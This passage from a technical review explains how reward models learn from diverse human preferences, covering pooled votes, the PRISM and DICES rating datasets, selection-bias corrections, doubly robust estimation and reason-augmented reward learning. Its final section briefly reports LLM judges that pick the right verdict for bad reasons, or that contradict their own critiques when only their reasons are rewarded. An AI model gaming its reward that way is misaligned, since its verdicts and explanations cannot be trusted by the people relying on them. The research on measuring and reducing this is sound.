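| Contradict themselves when asked twice | 28.6% | 49.9% | 28.6% |
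| Choose A all three times when asked three times | 27.3% | 13.8% | 30.4% |
| Average reward difference | −0.50 | +0.07 | +0.12 |

It takes a second vote to distinguish the students from the uniform population, and a third to distinguish them from the evenly divided one. Halpern and colleagues describe results in which two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole mix of types, but those results require further assumptions about how rewards depend on a response's features.

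Shirali and colleagues use pairs of votes from the same person to improve DPO. If m is the average reward difference and v is its variance across people, then

P(A preferred) ≈ sigmoid(m) + ½ sigmoid″(m) v,

where sigmoid″ is the second derivative. Ordinary DPO leaves out the last term. For the students, m is −0.5 and v is 5.25, so the first term alone predicts that 38% choose A. Adding the second gives 53%, close to the true 51.7%. They prove that no estimator of the usual kind can recover v from anonymous votes. With two votes per person it can be approximated, but not pinned down: v is 5.25 for the students and 2.46 for the evenly divided population, although both produce the same pairs of votes.

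Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, work out how many votes per person are enough. In one of their methods, a person who picks A in w out of d votes gets the score

H(w) − H(d − w), where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H(0) = 0.

Someone who picks A four times out of five scores 2.08 − 1 = 1.08. With d votes per person, the expected score is the sum of the first d terms of an infinite series that adds up to the person's true reward difference, so each extra vote brings it closer to that difference. For the students, the expected average is positive with up to four votes each and negative, as it should be, with five or more. The number of votes needed grows with the logarithm of 1/gap, where the gap is the smallest difference in average reward that the developer wants to detect, and no method can improve on that rate.

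Public data are far from meeting this requirement. Aiyer and Shao note that a January 2024 dataset from LM Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers, had 240,000 votes from about 90,000 users. That is fewer than three votes per user on average, across all questions.

Using repeated votes also means assuming that the votes are independent, but people may remember their first answer and stick to it. The theory also assumes that everyone is equally decisive. Suppose the poorer students had a difference of −1, so that they cared about the grant only as much as the others cared about leaving it out, but were four times as sensitive to any difference in reward. They would cast the same votes, but the average difference would be +0.4 instead of −0.5. Even with unlimited repeats, we couldn't tell whether they cared more or chose more consistently.

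#### One label from every group

A developer who knows which group each person belongs to can collect a label from every group for each pair of responses. Shirali and colleagues prove that DPO can then recover the right policy by training only on pairs where all the groups agree. For example, suppose there are ten equal groups, seven like the better-off students and three like the poorer ones. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the odds of all ten choosing A rather than all ten choosing B are e raised to the sum of their reward differences. That sum is −5, and dividing it by ten gives the correct average of −0.5.

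These ten groups would all agree in only about one of every 10,000 comparisons. With more than three groups, no training objective of this direct kind can also use the comparisons on which they disagree and still guarantee the right answer. The paper suggests fitting a separate reward model for each group and averaging the scores, which uses all the data but takes more compute and storage.

In a test with three simulated groups, who liked long, short and medium-length texts, the agreement method raised the reward model's agreement with the true average ranking from 89.6% to 93.9%. The gain is modest, given that the developer had to know every group and obtain a unanimous label for every pair.

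### When one group supplies most of the labels

Groups rarely contribute equal numbers of labels. Reweighting the raters can correct each group's share, but it doesn't recover how strong their preferences are. The students' votes would favour leaving out the grant even if the mix of raters matched the mix of users exactly.

Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, simulated groups with different preferences about how robots move, with one group supplying ten times as much data as the others. In one task, this majority wanted the robot to stay still, others wanted it to move fast, and everyone wanted it to keep out of certain areas. The pooled reward model learned the shared safety rule and scored safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour, but it also gave inflated scores to whatever suited the majority.

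Lin and Brown prove that a group's ranking becomes the pooled ranking once the group supplies more than a certain share of the labels. If people always choose the option they value more, that threshold is one half for two options. For ten options it can reach 90%, because a minority that ranks two options far apart can outvote a larger group that ranks them next to each other.

The goal was to reuse the safety rule in new tasks. Adding the pooled reward to a new task's reward worked poorly when the data were imbalanced, because it also rewarded the robot for pursuing the majority's old goal. The alternative method infers different kinds of users from the labels, learns a set of behaviours that suits each kind, and lets the robot choose only among those behaviours. Moving from balanced to imbalanced data lowered its normalised scores by less than 0.02, compared with at least 0.1 for the combined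 reward. The method depends on knowing which labels came from the same person, so it doesn't overcome the impossibility result. The simulated users were also designed to agree about safety, and real users may not agree.

### Labels that may not be preferences

Some labels may not reflect a preference at all, as Ghafouri and colleagues argue. In one of the two datasets they analysed, a person rated the same exchange of greetings three times, scoring it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

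Their finding that removing inconsistent raters flipped 18.6% of majority harm verdicts comes from the other dataset, PluriHarms, in which people scored prompts from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each rater with at least five scores in a theme, the researchers divided the variance of those scores by the variance expected in a random selection of the same person's scores. They treated a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

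They then simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five raters for each prompt and taking the majority verdict, with 50 as the cut-off for harm. Panels from the more consistent half of raters reached a different verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 17 prompts. Panels from the less consistent half did so on 11, so some verdicts are sensitive to any change in who sits on the panel.

Filtering out inconsistent raters changes the population, at least in its opinions. The more consistent raters gave scores about 13 points higher on average, so removing the others makes the panel stricter. Suppose that 70% of the consistent half and 40% of the inconsistent half call a prompt harmful. If the inconsistent half have no real opinions, 70% is the better estimate of what people with opinions think. If they are just more permissive, the answer for the whole population is 55%, and filtering leaves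 out the opinions of half of it.

The second explanation should be taken seriously because a theme can include both mild and severe prompts. A rater who distinguishes carefully between them will give widely varying scores and may look inconsistent by this ratio, while one who gives every prompt about self-harm 100 will look perfectly consistent. A developer also couldn't easily undo the shift by reweighting the remaining raters, since demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency.

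A fairer test would show people the same prompt again after a delay, or let them say they have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues prove that an option to abstain reveals how many people have no preference, that repeats reveal how much people stably disagree, and that neither can replace the other. The closest PluriHarms comes to repeats is three pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent. A rater's two scores for a pair were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. Most of these judgements therefore look reasonably stable, but it is still unknown whether filtering out the rest would improve a reward model.

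### When pooling works

Pooling does little harm when the groups agree. If everyone prefers safe responses to unsafe ones, a reward model that can score each response freely will score the safe ones higher. But Halpern and colleagues describe cases in which a model that has to score responses from a limited set of features ranks two responses in the opposite order from a unanimous vote. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooling also gives the same ranking as the average reward when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response. The grant example doesn't meet this condition because income matters far more for one response than for the other.

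Sometimes the developer only wants to know which of two responses users would choose more often. The pooled share of 51.7% is then the answer, and the strength of people's preferences is irrelevant. This target is defensible, and Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

With three or more responses, though, pooling can rank another response above one that wins every head-to-head vote, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out. Suppose that 60% of people rank A first, B second and C third, while 40% rank B first, C second and A third. A beats both B and C with 60% of the vote. B loses to A but beats C unanimously, so its average win rate is 70%, compared with 60% for A, and the pooled model puts B first. A developer who wants A to come first can replace the votes on each pair with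 the majority's choice before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, this ranks responses by the number of head-to-head votes they win, which is known as the Copeland rule. But 40% of people rank A last and nobody ranks B last, so B may well be the better compromise.

There is also a limit to how much average reward pooling can lose. Suppose that all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with reward differences multiplied by β, so that a larger β means more decisive choices. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) proves that the best achievable average is at most

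β(1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

times the average for the Borda winner. When β is 4, this is about 4.1. The students fit this scale if A is worth 0.25 and B nothing to the better-off, and A is worth nothing and B 1 to the rest. The averages are then 0.175 for A and 0.3 for B, a ratio of 1.7. For large β, Halpern and colleagues report that no method can guarantee a ratio below about β/2 from one comparison per person. A cleverer way of counting the same votes could therefore at best halve the worst-case loss.

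## Ratings from the wrong population: PRISM and DICES

Many of the remedies for pooled votes depend on knowing who cast each vote, and two public datasets provide that information. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot answers, and DICES contains judgements of whether a chatbot's replies are safe. Neither set of raters represents the public, let alone the users of a particular product, but a developer can use the raters' recorded traits to correct for some of the difference.

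### Who rated what

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants first answered a survey about their age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, work and country, and about how they wanted an AI system to behave. The researchers then asked each participant to hold six conversations with language models: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four models answered each opening message. Participants scored each answer on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect", and the software stored the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100. After each conversation they wrote a comment, on average 29 words long, about what was good or bad. PRISM therefore has ratings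 and a kind of rationale, but no outcomes.

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) uses conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. In the smaller of its two sets, 123 raters in the United States each judged the last reply in all 350 conversations. They answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to 16 questions about problems such as harmful content, unfair bias and misinformation, and a single "yes" made the overall rating unsafe. The researchers recorded each rater's gender, ethnicity and age group.

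The larger DICES set has 990 conversations, each judged by 60 to 70 of its 173 raters, who come from the United States and India. *SimBench* (2025) uses this set to test how well language models imitate groups of people, and lists education among the raters' recorded traits. In its sample conversation, the chatbot only tells someone that they don't have to talk to it.

Neither dataset is a random sample of a population. Prolific matched PRISM's British and American samples to the census by age, ethnicity and gender, though some mismatch remained. PRISM as a whole has too many white, Western and educated people, and nearly all of its text is in English. For DICES, Aroyo and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 combinations of age and ethnicity. This makes groups easier to compare, but small groups make up a far larger share of the raters than of the population.

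Kirk and colleagues tested how much the choice of raters matters by drawing panels from the American sample, letting each panel pick the model it scored highest on average, and checking how well that model suited other people. Panels of 100 men tended to pick models that suited the whole sample less well than those picked by representative panels of 100. Panels of 100 white people tended to pick models that suited the whole sample better than the representative panels' picks, but suited participants who weren't white less well. Even the most popular model came top only 45% of the time against three others.

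Ratings depend on the conversation as well as on who gives them. Zephyr 7B ranked high on controversial topics but not in ordinary conversations, while Claude 2 did the reverse. People also chose different topics. For example, older participants asked about travel more often than younger ones, so a model that gives good travel advice could seem better suited to older people than it is.

### Two separate faults

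Ratings can misrepresent users even when every rater is careful and honest. Raters may differ from users in their traits or in the conversations they judge, which statisticians call covariate shift. People who give ratings may also differ from those who never do, which is selection bias.

*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) reports that 104 of PRISM's 1,500 participants (6.9%) completed the survey but rated nothing. It also counts 19 of the 123 raters in the smaller DICES set (15.4%) as dropouts, although they finished the task. Aroyo and colleagues excluded those 19 for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label.

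Such exclusions have the same effect on the remaining ratings as raters dropping out. They may also remove genuine opinions, because a rater who considers all 350 conversations safe would give them all the same label.

### Recovering from selection bias

Suppose half of a chatbot's users are beginners and half are experienced. Of the beginners, 40% are satisfied and 15% leave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Of the experienced users, 80% are satisfied and 5% leave a rating. Overall, 60% of users are satisfied. But beginners leave three quarters of the ratings, so only 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 50% of ratings are positive. If the company knows who is a beginner, it can weight each group's satisfaction rate by its share of all users and get the correct figure of 60%.

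Bareinboim and Pearl give the general formula. Let F be 1 if a person leaves a rating and 0 otherwise, and let L now stand for the rating. Then

P(L | do(a)) = Σ_c P(L | a, c, F = 1) P(c).

The first factor comes from the ratings, and the second comes from a source that covers everyone, such as account records or a census. The formula works like the one for carrying preferences from raters to users. It requires that, among people with the same traits who see the same response, whether someone leaves a rating doesn't depend on what they think of the response. Adjusting for the traits must also remove any confounding between responses and ratings.

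Selection that depends only on the response does not bias the estimate for that response. If a long answer makes everyone less likely to rate it, whatever they think of it, the ratings it receives are still representative.

The formula fails if the judgement itself affects who leaves a rating. In the diagram on the right, an arrow runs directly from L to F, so they remain dependent even if we hold traits fixed.

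```
   Traits affect            The judgement affects
   who rates                who rates

   C ----> L                C ----> L
   |                                |
   v                                v
   F                                F
```

Suppose again that 60% of users are satisfied, but now 5% of the satisfied and 15% of the dissatisfied leave a rating. Of every 1,000 users, 30 leave a thumbs-up and 60 leave a thumbs-down, so only a third of the ratings are positive. The company would receive the same ratings in very different worlds:

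| Satisfied users | Satisfied users who rate | Dissatisfied users who rate | Thumbs-up per 1,000 users | Thumbs-down per 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 9% | 9% | 30 | 60 |
| 60% | 5% | 15% | 30 | 60 |
| 90% | 3.3% | 60% | 30 | 60 |

With no further information, the share of satisfied users could be anywhere from 3% to 94%. Bareinboim and Pearl state that no method can recover the true share in such a case without stronger assumptions.

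The company needs to know how much more often dissatisfied users leave ratings. If k is the ratio of the two response rates, then

satisfied users / dissatisfied users = k × (thumbs-up / thumbs-down).

When k is 3, the right-hand side is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, so 60% of users are satisfied. If the company wrongly assumed that k was 2, it would estimate 50%, and if it assumed 5, it would estimate 71%. It could find k by surveying a random sample of users, provided nearly all of them reply.

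Comparing two versions of the chatbot is easier. Suppose a second version satisfies 75% of users and the response rates stay the same. Half of its ratings are then positive, compared with a third for the first version. The ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down doubles from 0.5 to 1, and the true ratio of satisfied to dissatisfied users also doubles, from 1.5 to 3. Bareinboim and Pearl note that this comparison, called an odds ratio, can stay accurate when selection biases other measures. The company can tell that the second version satisfies more users, but not how many users either version satisfies.

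#### Attempts to correct user feedback

In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) simulated this problem with UltraFeedback, treating GPT-4's overall scores as the truth. Across the biases they tried, the raw share of positive ratings was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points. They grouped conversations by topic and weighted each topic by its share of all conversations. This corrects the bias only if, within each topic, satisfied and dissatisfied people are equally likely to leave ratings. Versions of their method with only vague assumptions about response rates were still wrong by 22 to 33 points.

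Adding approximate knowledge of the response rates reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that a company can get what it needs from its feedback channel without any correct labels, but the counts alone aren't enough, since all three worlds in the table produce the same counts. The company would need other evidence, such as a survey, and a wrong guess about the rates would bias the result.

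Written feedback can also make people seem less satisfied than they are. *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (2026) describes two surveys in which many people who were satisfied overall left negative comments, perhaps hoping that someone would fix a particular fault. The researchers adjust their survey results by raking, which changes people's weights until the sample matches the population on each chosen trait. This helps if those traits explain who responds, but not if people respond because they have a complaint.

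### The doubly robust estimator

Guerdan and colleagues correct for covariate shift and dropouts together, as long as both depend only on what the developer has recorded. Suppose a developer wants to know the average helpfulness score, from 1 to 100, that a health chatbot's users would give its answers. The developer invites 1,000 raters and records their ages.

| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
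| Share of invited raters | 80% | 20% |
| Share of them who finish | 80% | 50% |
| Share of users | 40% | 60% |
| Average score | 70 | 50 |

The users' average would be 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 50 = 58. But the developer receives 640 ratings from younger people and only 100 from older people, so the raw average of these ratings is about 67. The estimator has three steps.

1. Fit a model to the finished ratings, use it to predict the users' scores, and average the predictions. Suppose the model correctly predicts 70 for younger people but wrongly predicts 60 for older people. The average prediction is then 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 60 = 64.
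2. Give each finished rating a weight. The weight is the ratio of that kind of person's share among users to their share among invited raters, divided by their chance of finishing. This is (0.4 / 0.8) / 0.8 = 0.625 for younger people and (0.6 / 0.2) / 0.5 = 6 for older people.
3. Subtract the prediction from each finished rating, multiply the difference by the weight, and add up the results. Divide the total by the number of invited raters and add it to the average prediction. The differences average 0 for younger people and −10 for older people, so the correction is 100 × 6 × (−10) / 1,000 = −6. The final estimate is 64 − 6 = 58.

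In the general version, w stands for everything recorded about the rater and the conversation, μ̂(w) for the predicted score and α̂(w) for the estimated weight. With n* users and n invited raters, the estimate is

(1/n*) Σ_users μ̂(w) + (1/n) Σ_raters F α̂(w) [L − μ̂(w)].

F is 1 for people who finish, so people who don't finish add nothing to the second sum.

#### Why one good component is enough

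In the example, correct weights fixed a bad prediction. If the predictions had been correct, even bad weights would have done no harm, because the differences between ratings and predictions would have averaged zero in each age group, making the correction zero with any weights.

To show this in general, let μ(w) and α(w) be the correct predictions and weights, E an average over invited raters and E* an average over users. Leaving aside sampling error, the estimate is wrong by

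E*[μ̂(w) − μ(w)] − E[F α̂(w) (μ̂(w) − μ(w))].

The correct weights turn an average over raters into an average over users, so E*[g(w)] = E[F α(w) g(w)] for any function g. Applying this to the first term gives

error = E[F (α(w) − α̂(w)) (μ̂(w) − μ(w))].

The error is the average product of the mistake in the weights and the mistake in the predictions, so it is zero if either the weights or the predictions are correct. If the developer forgot about dropouts, it would give older raters a weight of 3 instead of 6. Older people who finish make up a tenth of those invited, and the prediction of 60 for them is 10 points too high, so the estimate would be 0.1 × 3 × 10 = 3 points too high.

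In practice the weights and the predictions are both somewhat wrong, and multiplying their errors helps here too. If sixteen times as much data halves each error, their product falls to a quarter, as does ordinary sampling error. To guarantee valid confidence intervals, Guerdan and colleagues require the product to fall slightly faster than sampling error, and both errors to approach zero as the data grows.

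To keep fitting separate from correction, the program also splits the raters into five groups and corrects each group with models fitted to the other four. Without this split, a model that had memorised the ratings would appear to make no mistakes and would receive no correction.

#### Estimating the weights

Weights are easy to calculate for two age groups but hard for conversations, which rarely repeat. Guerdan and colleagues therefore reduce each exchange to 15 numbers that represent its content. The usual method then estimates how common each kind of record is in the two populations, estimates the chance of finishing, and divides the first estimate by the second. When the chance of finishing is small, a slight error in estimating it changes the weight a lot.

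Their preferred version learns the weights in one step by choosing the function β(w) that minimises

E[F β(w)²] − 2E*[β(w)],

which they call a Riesz loss. Older people who finish make up 10% of invited raters, and older people make up 60% of users, so their part of the expression is 0.1β² − 1.2β. This is lowest at β = 6, the correct weight, without any separate estimate of the dropout rate.

### Language models that play raters

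Guerdan and colleagues also prompt a language model to rate each response as a person of a given gender, race, age and education. Averaging these simulated ratings would give an estimate without any human raters, but the estimate would include the language model's biases. The estimator therefore uses a simulated rating J only as an extra input to the prediction, which becomes μ̂(w, j).

If the language model always rates ten points too high, the prediction model can learn from the human ratings to subtract ten, and if the simulated ratings are useless, it can learn to ignore them. Good simulated ratings improve the predictions, so mistakes in the weights matter less. But a simulated rater uses only the recorded traits and the conversation, so it can't show how an unrecorded trait affects people's ratings.

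### How the estimator performed in simulations

The researchers tested the estimator in three settings. In the fully synthetic one, they generated all the traits and ratings from known formulas. The other two are semi-synthetic, meaning they combine real and simulated data.

The PRISM test used 1,000 real conversations, but GPT-5 produced the "human" ratings. The source conversations were about controversial topics, and the target conversations were unguided. The DICES test used 300 conversations with 25 human ratings each. Each source conversation involved one type of harm, and each target conversation involved several. Guerdan and colleagues describe the DICES ratings as running from 1 to 4, but the original raters answered "yes", "no" or "unsure", and only experts graded harm on a four-point scale, so the simulated ratings aren't simply the raters' original answers.

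In both semi-synthetic tests, the researchers changed the mix of raters from one based on DICES to one based on the US census. For example, the share of white raters rose from 25% to about 61%, and the share with a college degree fell from 65% to 38%. They also deleted some ratings to simulate raters dropping out.

The table shows the average error and the coverage, which is the share of trials in which the 95% confidence interval contained the true value. Coverage should be close to 95%. The figures are averages over different levels of covariate shift, dropout and quality of the simulated ratings, with 40 trials per condition.

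| Method | Synthetic: error | Synthetic: coverage | PRISM: error | PRISM: coverage | DICES: error | DICES: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw average of human ratings | 0.73 | 6% | 1.30 | 0% | 0.10 | 0% |
| Average of simulated ratings | 0.37 | 0% | 10.00 | 0% | 0.34 | 0% |
| Reweighting alone | 0.48 | 0% | 25.49 | 0% | 0.17 | 7% |
| Prediction alone | 0.06 | 44% | 0.83 | 2% | 0.05 | 4% |
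| PPI++ | 0.69 | 3% | 1.03 | 0% | 0.06 | 1% |
| RePPI | 0.10 | 56% | 0.63 | 66% | 0.04 | 40% |
| Doubly robust, usual weights | 0.07 | 85% | 0.68 | 82% | 0.05 | 32% |
| Doubly robust, Riesz loss | 0.03 | 100% | 0.46 | 93% | 0.02 | 86% |

PPI++ and RePPI also combine human and simulated ratings, but they assume the human ratings are a random sample from the target population. The doubly robust estimator with the Riesz loss had the smallest error and the best coverage in all three settings, though its coverage on DICES was well below 95%.

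Reweighting alone did very badly on PRISM. The algebra suggests this is because reweighting multiplies errors in the weights by people's whole scores, while the doubly robust estimator multiplies them only by errors in the predictions.

The advantage on PRISM is smaller than the coverage figures make it look. The raw average was off by only 1.3 points on a 100-point scale, and its intervals missed the true value partly because they were about 1.5 points wide. Reducing the error to 0.46 points matters for comparing two very similar models, but probably not for much else.

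The Riesz version kept valid coverage at higher levels of sampling bias than the other methods did. It worked under moderate covariate shift and at a range of dropout rates, whereas RePPI failed badly even at dropout rates like those Guerdan and colleagues found in the original datasets. In the synthetic setting, some simpler methods did better as more people dropped out, because the remaining raters happened to resemble the target population. Correcting for only one of the two problems, covariate shift or dropout, could therefore make an estimate worse.

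The quality of the simulated ratings also mattered. On PRISM and DICES, the Riesz version had valid coverage when the simulated ratings had a correlation of at least 0.65 with the human ratings. But the researchers made most of the simulated ratings by adding noise to the human ones. Those ratings therefore contained information about a person's opinion that a language model wouldn't have, which violates one of the method's assumptions.

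A further test on DICES used ratings from real language models and is more convincing. GPT-5's ratings had a correlation of 0.43 with the human ratings, compared with 0.23 for GPT-4o Mini's, and led to better coverage. The Riesz version covered the true value much more often than RePPI did, whichever language model supplied the ratings.

### People with the same recorded traits may still rate differently

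The estimator leaves out the selection node at L, so it assumes that people with the same recorded traits who judge the same kind of conversation give the same mix of ratings in both populations. Individuals may still disagree, as PRISM's participants did even when they asked the same question.

The semi-synthetic tests can't show whether raters and users meet this condition. GPT-5 supplied the ratings for both populations in the PRISM test, and a single pool of raters supplied them in the DICES test. Neither test included users who might judge differently from paid raters.

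In the smaller DICES set, a safety expert and the majority of raters disagreed on 34% of the conversations. In nearly all of these, the expert considered the conversation unsafe and the majority considered it safe. The experts also write the guidelines for raters. Matching the two groups by age, gender and ethnicity seems unlikely to remove a difference that comes from training and role.

Kirk and colleagues also compared PRISM with votes from Chatbot Arena (later renamed LM Arena). GPT models ranked significantly lower in PRISM, while some open models, including Zephyr 7B, ranked significantly higher. The researchers suggest that differences in topics, participants or incentives could explain this. A developer could adjust for topics, but has no record of Arena voters' traits and can't easily adjust for the difference between paid raters and volunteers.

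An unrecorded trait could mislead the health chatbot's developer. Suppose older people with a chronic illness give its answers an average score of 30, while other older people give 55. Only 20% of the older raters are ill, so their average is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 55 = 50, as before. But 70% of the older users are ill, so their average would be 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 55 = 37.5. The average for all users would then be 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 37.5 = 50.5.

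If the developer records only age, the estimator still gives 58, which is 7.5 points too high, even though the predictions match the average ratings of new younger and older raters and the weights reproduce the users' mix of ages exactly. Simulated ratings don't help, because the language model has no information about who is ill. Inviting more raters would only narrow the confidence interval around 58.

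As in the accounting case, ratings from a sample of users would reveal the problem. Alternatively, the developer could ask raters about their health and find out how many of its users are ill. If illness doesn't affect who finishes, adding illness to the weights would give the correct 50.5. But only about 20 of the 100 older people who finished would be ill, and their ratings would carry 42% of the total weight, so the developer would need to recruit more ill older people to get a precise answer.

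## Written reasons added to preference labels

Ratings and choices don't show what people liked about a response, even when weights correct for who gave the ratings. When two qualities always occur together, choices can't show which one people preferred, but a short written reason might. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* introduces ReCouPLe, a method that trains a reward model on choices and reasons together.

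In the paper's example, a robot arm should handle the larger of two cubes. In all the training comparisons for one task, the larger cube is red and the smaller one is blue. A reward model can fit every label by rewarding red, and it will then give the wrong answer when the larger cube is blue. ReCouPLe uses the reason for the choice, "the cube is larger", as well as the labels.

### How a reason becomes a direction

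A language model, which stays fixed during training, turns the task description into a list of numbers, θ, and the reason into another list of the same length, ψ. A second network learns to turn each recorded robot movement into a third list, φ. The reward for a movement is the dot product φ · θ, which multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds the results.

We can picture each list as an arrow, so ψ points in a particular direction. ReCouPLe splits φ into the part that lies along ψ and the part at right angles to it:

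φ∥ = ((φ · ψ) / (ψ · ψ)) ψ and φ⊥ = φ − φ∥.

The reward splits in the same way, into r∥ = φ∥ · θ and r⊥ = φ⊥ · θ.

Suppose that each list has only two numbers, with ψ = (1, 0) and θ = (0.8, 0.6). Two quite different networks could then fit the same label:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| φ for the preferred movement | (2.5, 1) | (1, 3) |
| φ for the other movement | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Difference in r∥ | 1.2 | 0 |
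| Difference in r⊥ | 0 | 1.2 |

The total reward differs by 1.2 in both networks, so under the Bradley-Terry formula both predict that the preferred movement wins 77% of the time. Ordinary training can't choose between them. ReCouPLe's loss favours network 1, and has three parts:

1. The reason loss applies the Bradley-Terry formula to r∥ alone. Network 1 still predicts 77%, but network 2 predicts only 50%.
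2. The consistency loss discourages the network from explaining the choice through r⊥. A strict version adds the squared difference in r⊥, which is 0 for network 1 and 1.44 for network 2. A looser version lets r⊥ differ but favours networks in which r∥ differs more, and keeps the ordinary loss on the total reward.
3. A final term penalises the network if r∥ makes up more than a set share of the reward, so that it doesn't push everything into the direction of the reason.

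However, this loss does not force ψ to represent size. If the larger cube is always red, a network could use ψ to represent redness and fit the data equally well. The method needs a second task with the same reason but the opposite colours, so that using ψ for redness would give the wrong answers. A network could still learn a separate colour rule for each task, but sharing ψ between tasks makes that harder. In all the paper's tests, ReCouPLe was trained on at least two tasks.

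The formula for r∥ also contains the product ψ · θ, which is zero when the language model's representations of the reason and the task description are orthogonal. The reason then has no effect on the reward. A reason's influence therefore depends partly on how the model represents the two texts, not only on how much the person cared. This wasn't a problem with the cubes because the task descriptions already mentioned the larger cube, but it might be for a reason like "it sounded kind" given about an answer to a tax question.

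### Results when the correlations break

The researchers built the cube tasks in a robot simulator and generated 1,000 comparisons per task, or 500 when the networks worked from images. They then swapped the colours. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each reward model got right after the swap. The models in every row but the first trained on two tasks. The "extra score" method also learns from reasons but doesn't split the reward.

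| | Picking up, from object data | Placing, from object data | Picking up, from images | Pushing, from images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only, one task | 54.0 | 83.0 | 16.7 | 61.0 |
| Labels only, two tasks | 60.0 | 82.0 | 16.7 | 67.3 |
| Reasons as an extra score | 62.0 | 80.0 | 29.0 | 81.3 |
| ReCouPLe, strict | 82.0 | 94.0 | 70.7 | 98.7 |
| ReCouPLe, looser | 63.3 | 80.7 | 43.3 | 92.7 |

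Guessing would score 50%, so a score of 16.7% means the model mostly followed colour. The strict version did best in all four columns, but not in every test. With four training tasks and object data, it scored 86.0% on pulling, and labels alone scored 90.7%.

When only a quarter of the comparisons had reasons, the strict version still scored 78.3% on picking up from object data. But every reason in this test was the same sentence, so it hardly mattered which ones were missing. Replacing that sentence with 16 different wordings raised the score from 82.0% to 86.7%.

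In a second set of tests, the researchers checked whether the reward model could handle a new task. They trained it on pushing a puck, pushing a puck past a wall and carrying a puck past a wall, then tested it on carrying a puck with no wall. The simulator's own reward is a sum of components, such as a firm grip or closeness to the goal. The researchers used this reward to generate the preference labels, then picked a reason for each label at random, favouring the components that contributed most to the difference in reward between the two behaviours. If grip contributed 2 and closeness 1, for instance, they would cite grip 73% of the time.

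On the new task, the strict version scored 66.3% and the looser one 62.7%, compared with 54.7% for labels alone. The test used only 100 comparisons, so the size of the gain is uncertain. On one of the familiar tasks, pushing past a wall, both versions scored lower than labels alone, at 84.3% and 82.3% compared with 89.3%.

In all these tests, the researchers generated the reasons from the same reward as the labels instead of collecting them from people, so the reasons were always true. The results show how much accurate reasons can add, which is an upper limit on what to expect from reasons people write.

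### Training with people's reasons

In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) had people compare 350 pairs of paths taken by a simulated off-road robot and tick reasons for their choices, such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". The reward model learned to predict both the choices and the ticked reasons. The researchers also tried regularisation, which penalises rewards that are very large or change abruptly and needs no extra data. They then trained robots with a low or a high weight on the learned reward. Three annotators compared the resulting paths without knowing which method had produced them.

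| | Reached the goal, low weight | Reached the goal, high weight | Annotators preferred, low weight | Annotators preferred, high weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 66.7% | 65.0% | 33.1% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% | 65.4% | 66.6% |
| Choices and regularisation | 75.0% | 81.7% | 68.3% | 81.8% |
| All three | 78.3% | 73.3% | 67.2% | 80.0% |

Reasons helped a good deal compared with choices alone, but regularisation did better in every column and required no extra data. Adding reasons to regularisation raised the success rate at the low weight and lowered it at the high one, though with so few runs these differences could be due to chance. A comparison with choices alone can overstate the value of reasons.

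#### Language models that judge responses

Some reward models are language models that write a critique of two responses before picking one. Because there are only two possible verdicts, a model can often be right for a bad reason. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained such reward models on HelpSteer3 with and without the annotators' reasons, keeping everything else the same. GPT-5 first split each annotator's explanation into separate points. During training, another language model checked which of these points matched the reasons the reward model listed.

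The judge's reward was zero if its verdict was wrong. If the verdict was right, the reward was higher when the judge's list matched more of the annotator's points and put the matches earlier. For example, if an annotator made three points and the first and third items in the judge's list matched two of them, the reward was (1/1 + 2/3) / 3 = 0.56.

The smaller judge's average score on two benchmarks rose from 76.8% to 82.9%, and the larger one's from 80.3% to 84.6%. The share of a judge's critiques that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62% during training without the annotators' reasons, but fell almost to zero with them. Rewarding the reasons alone failed because the judge then gave verdicts that contradicted its own critiques.

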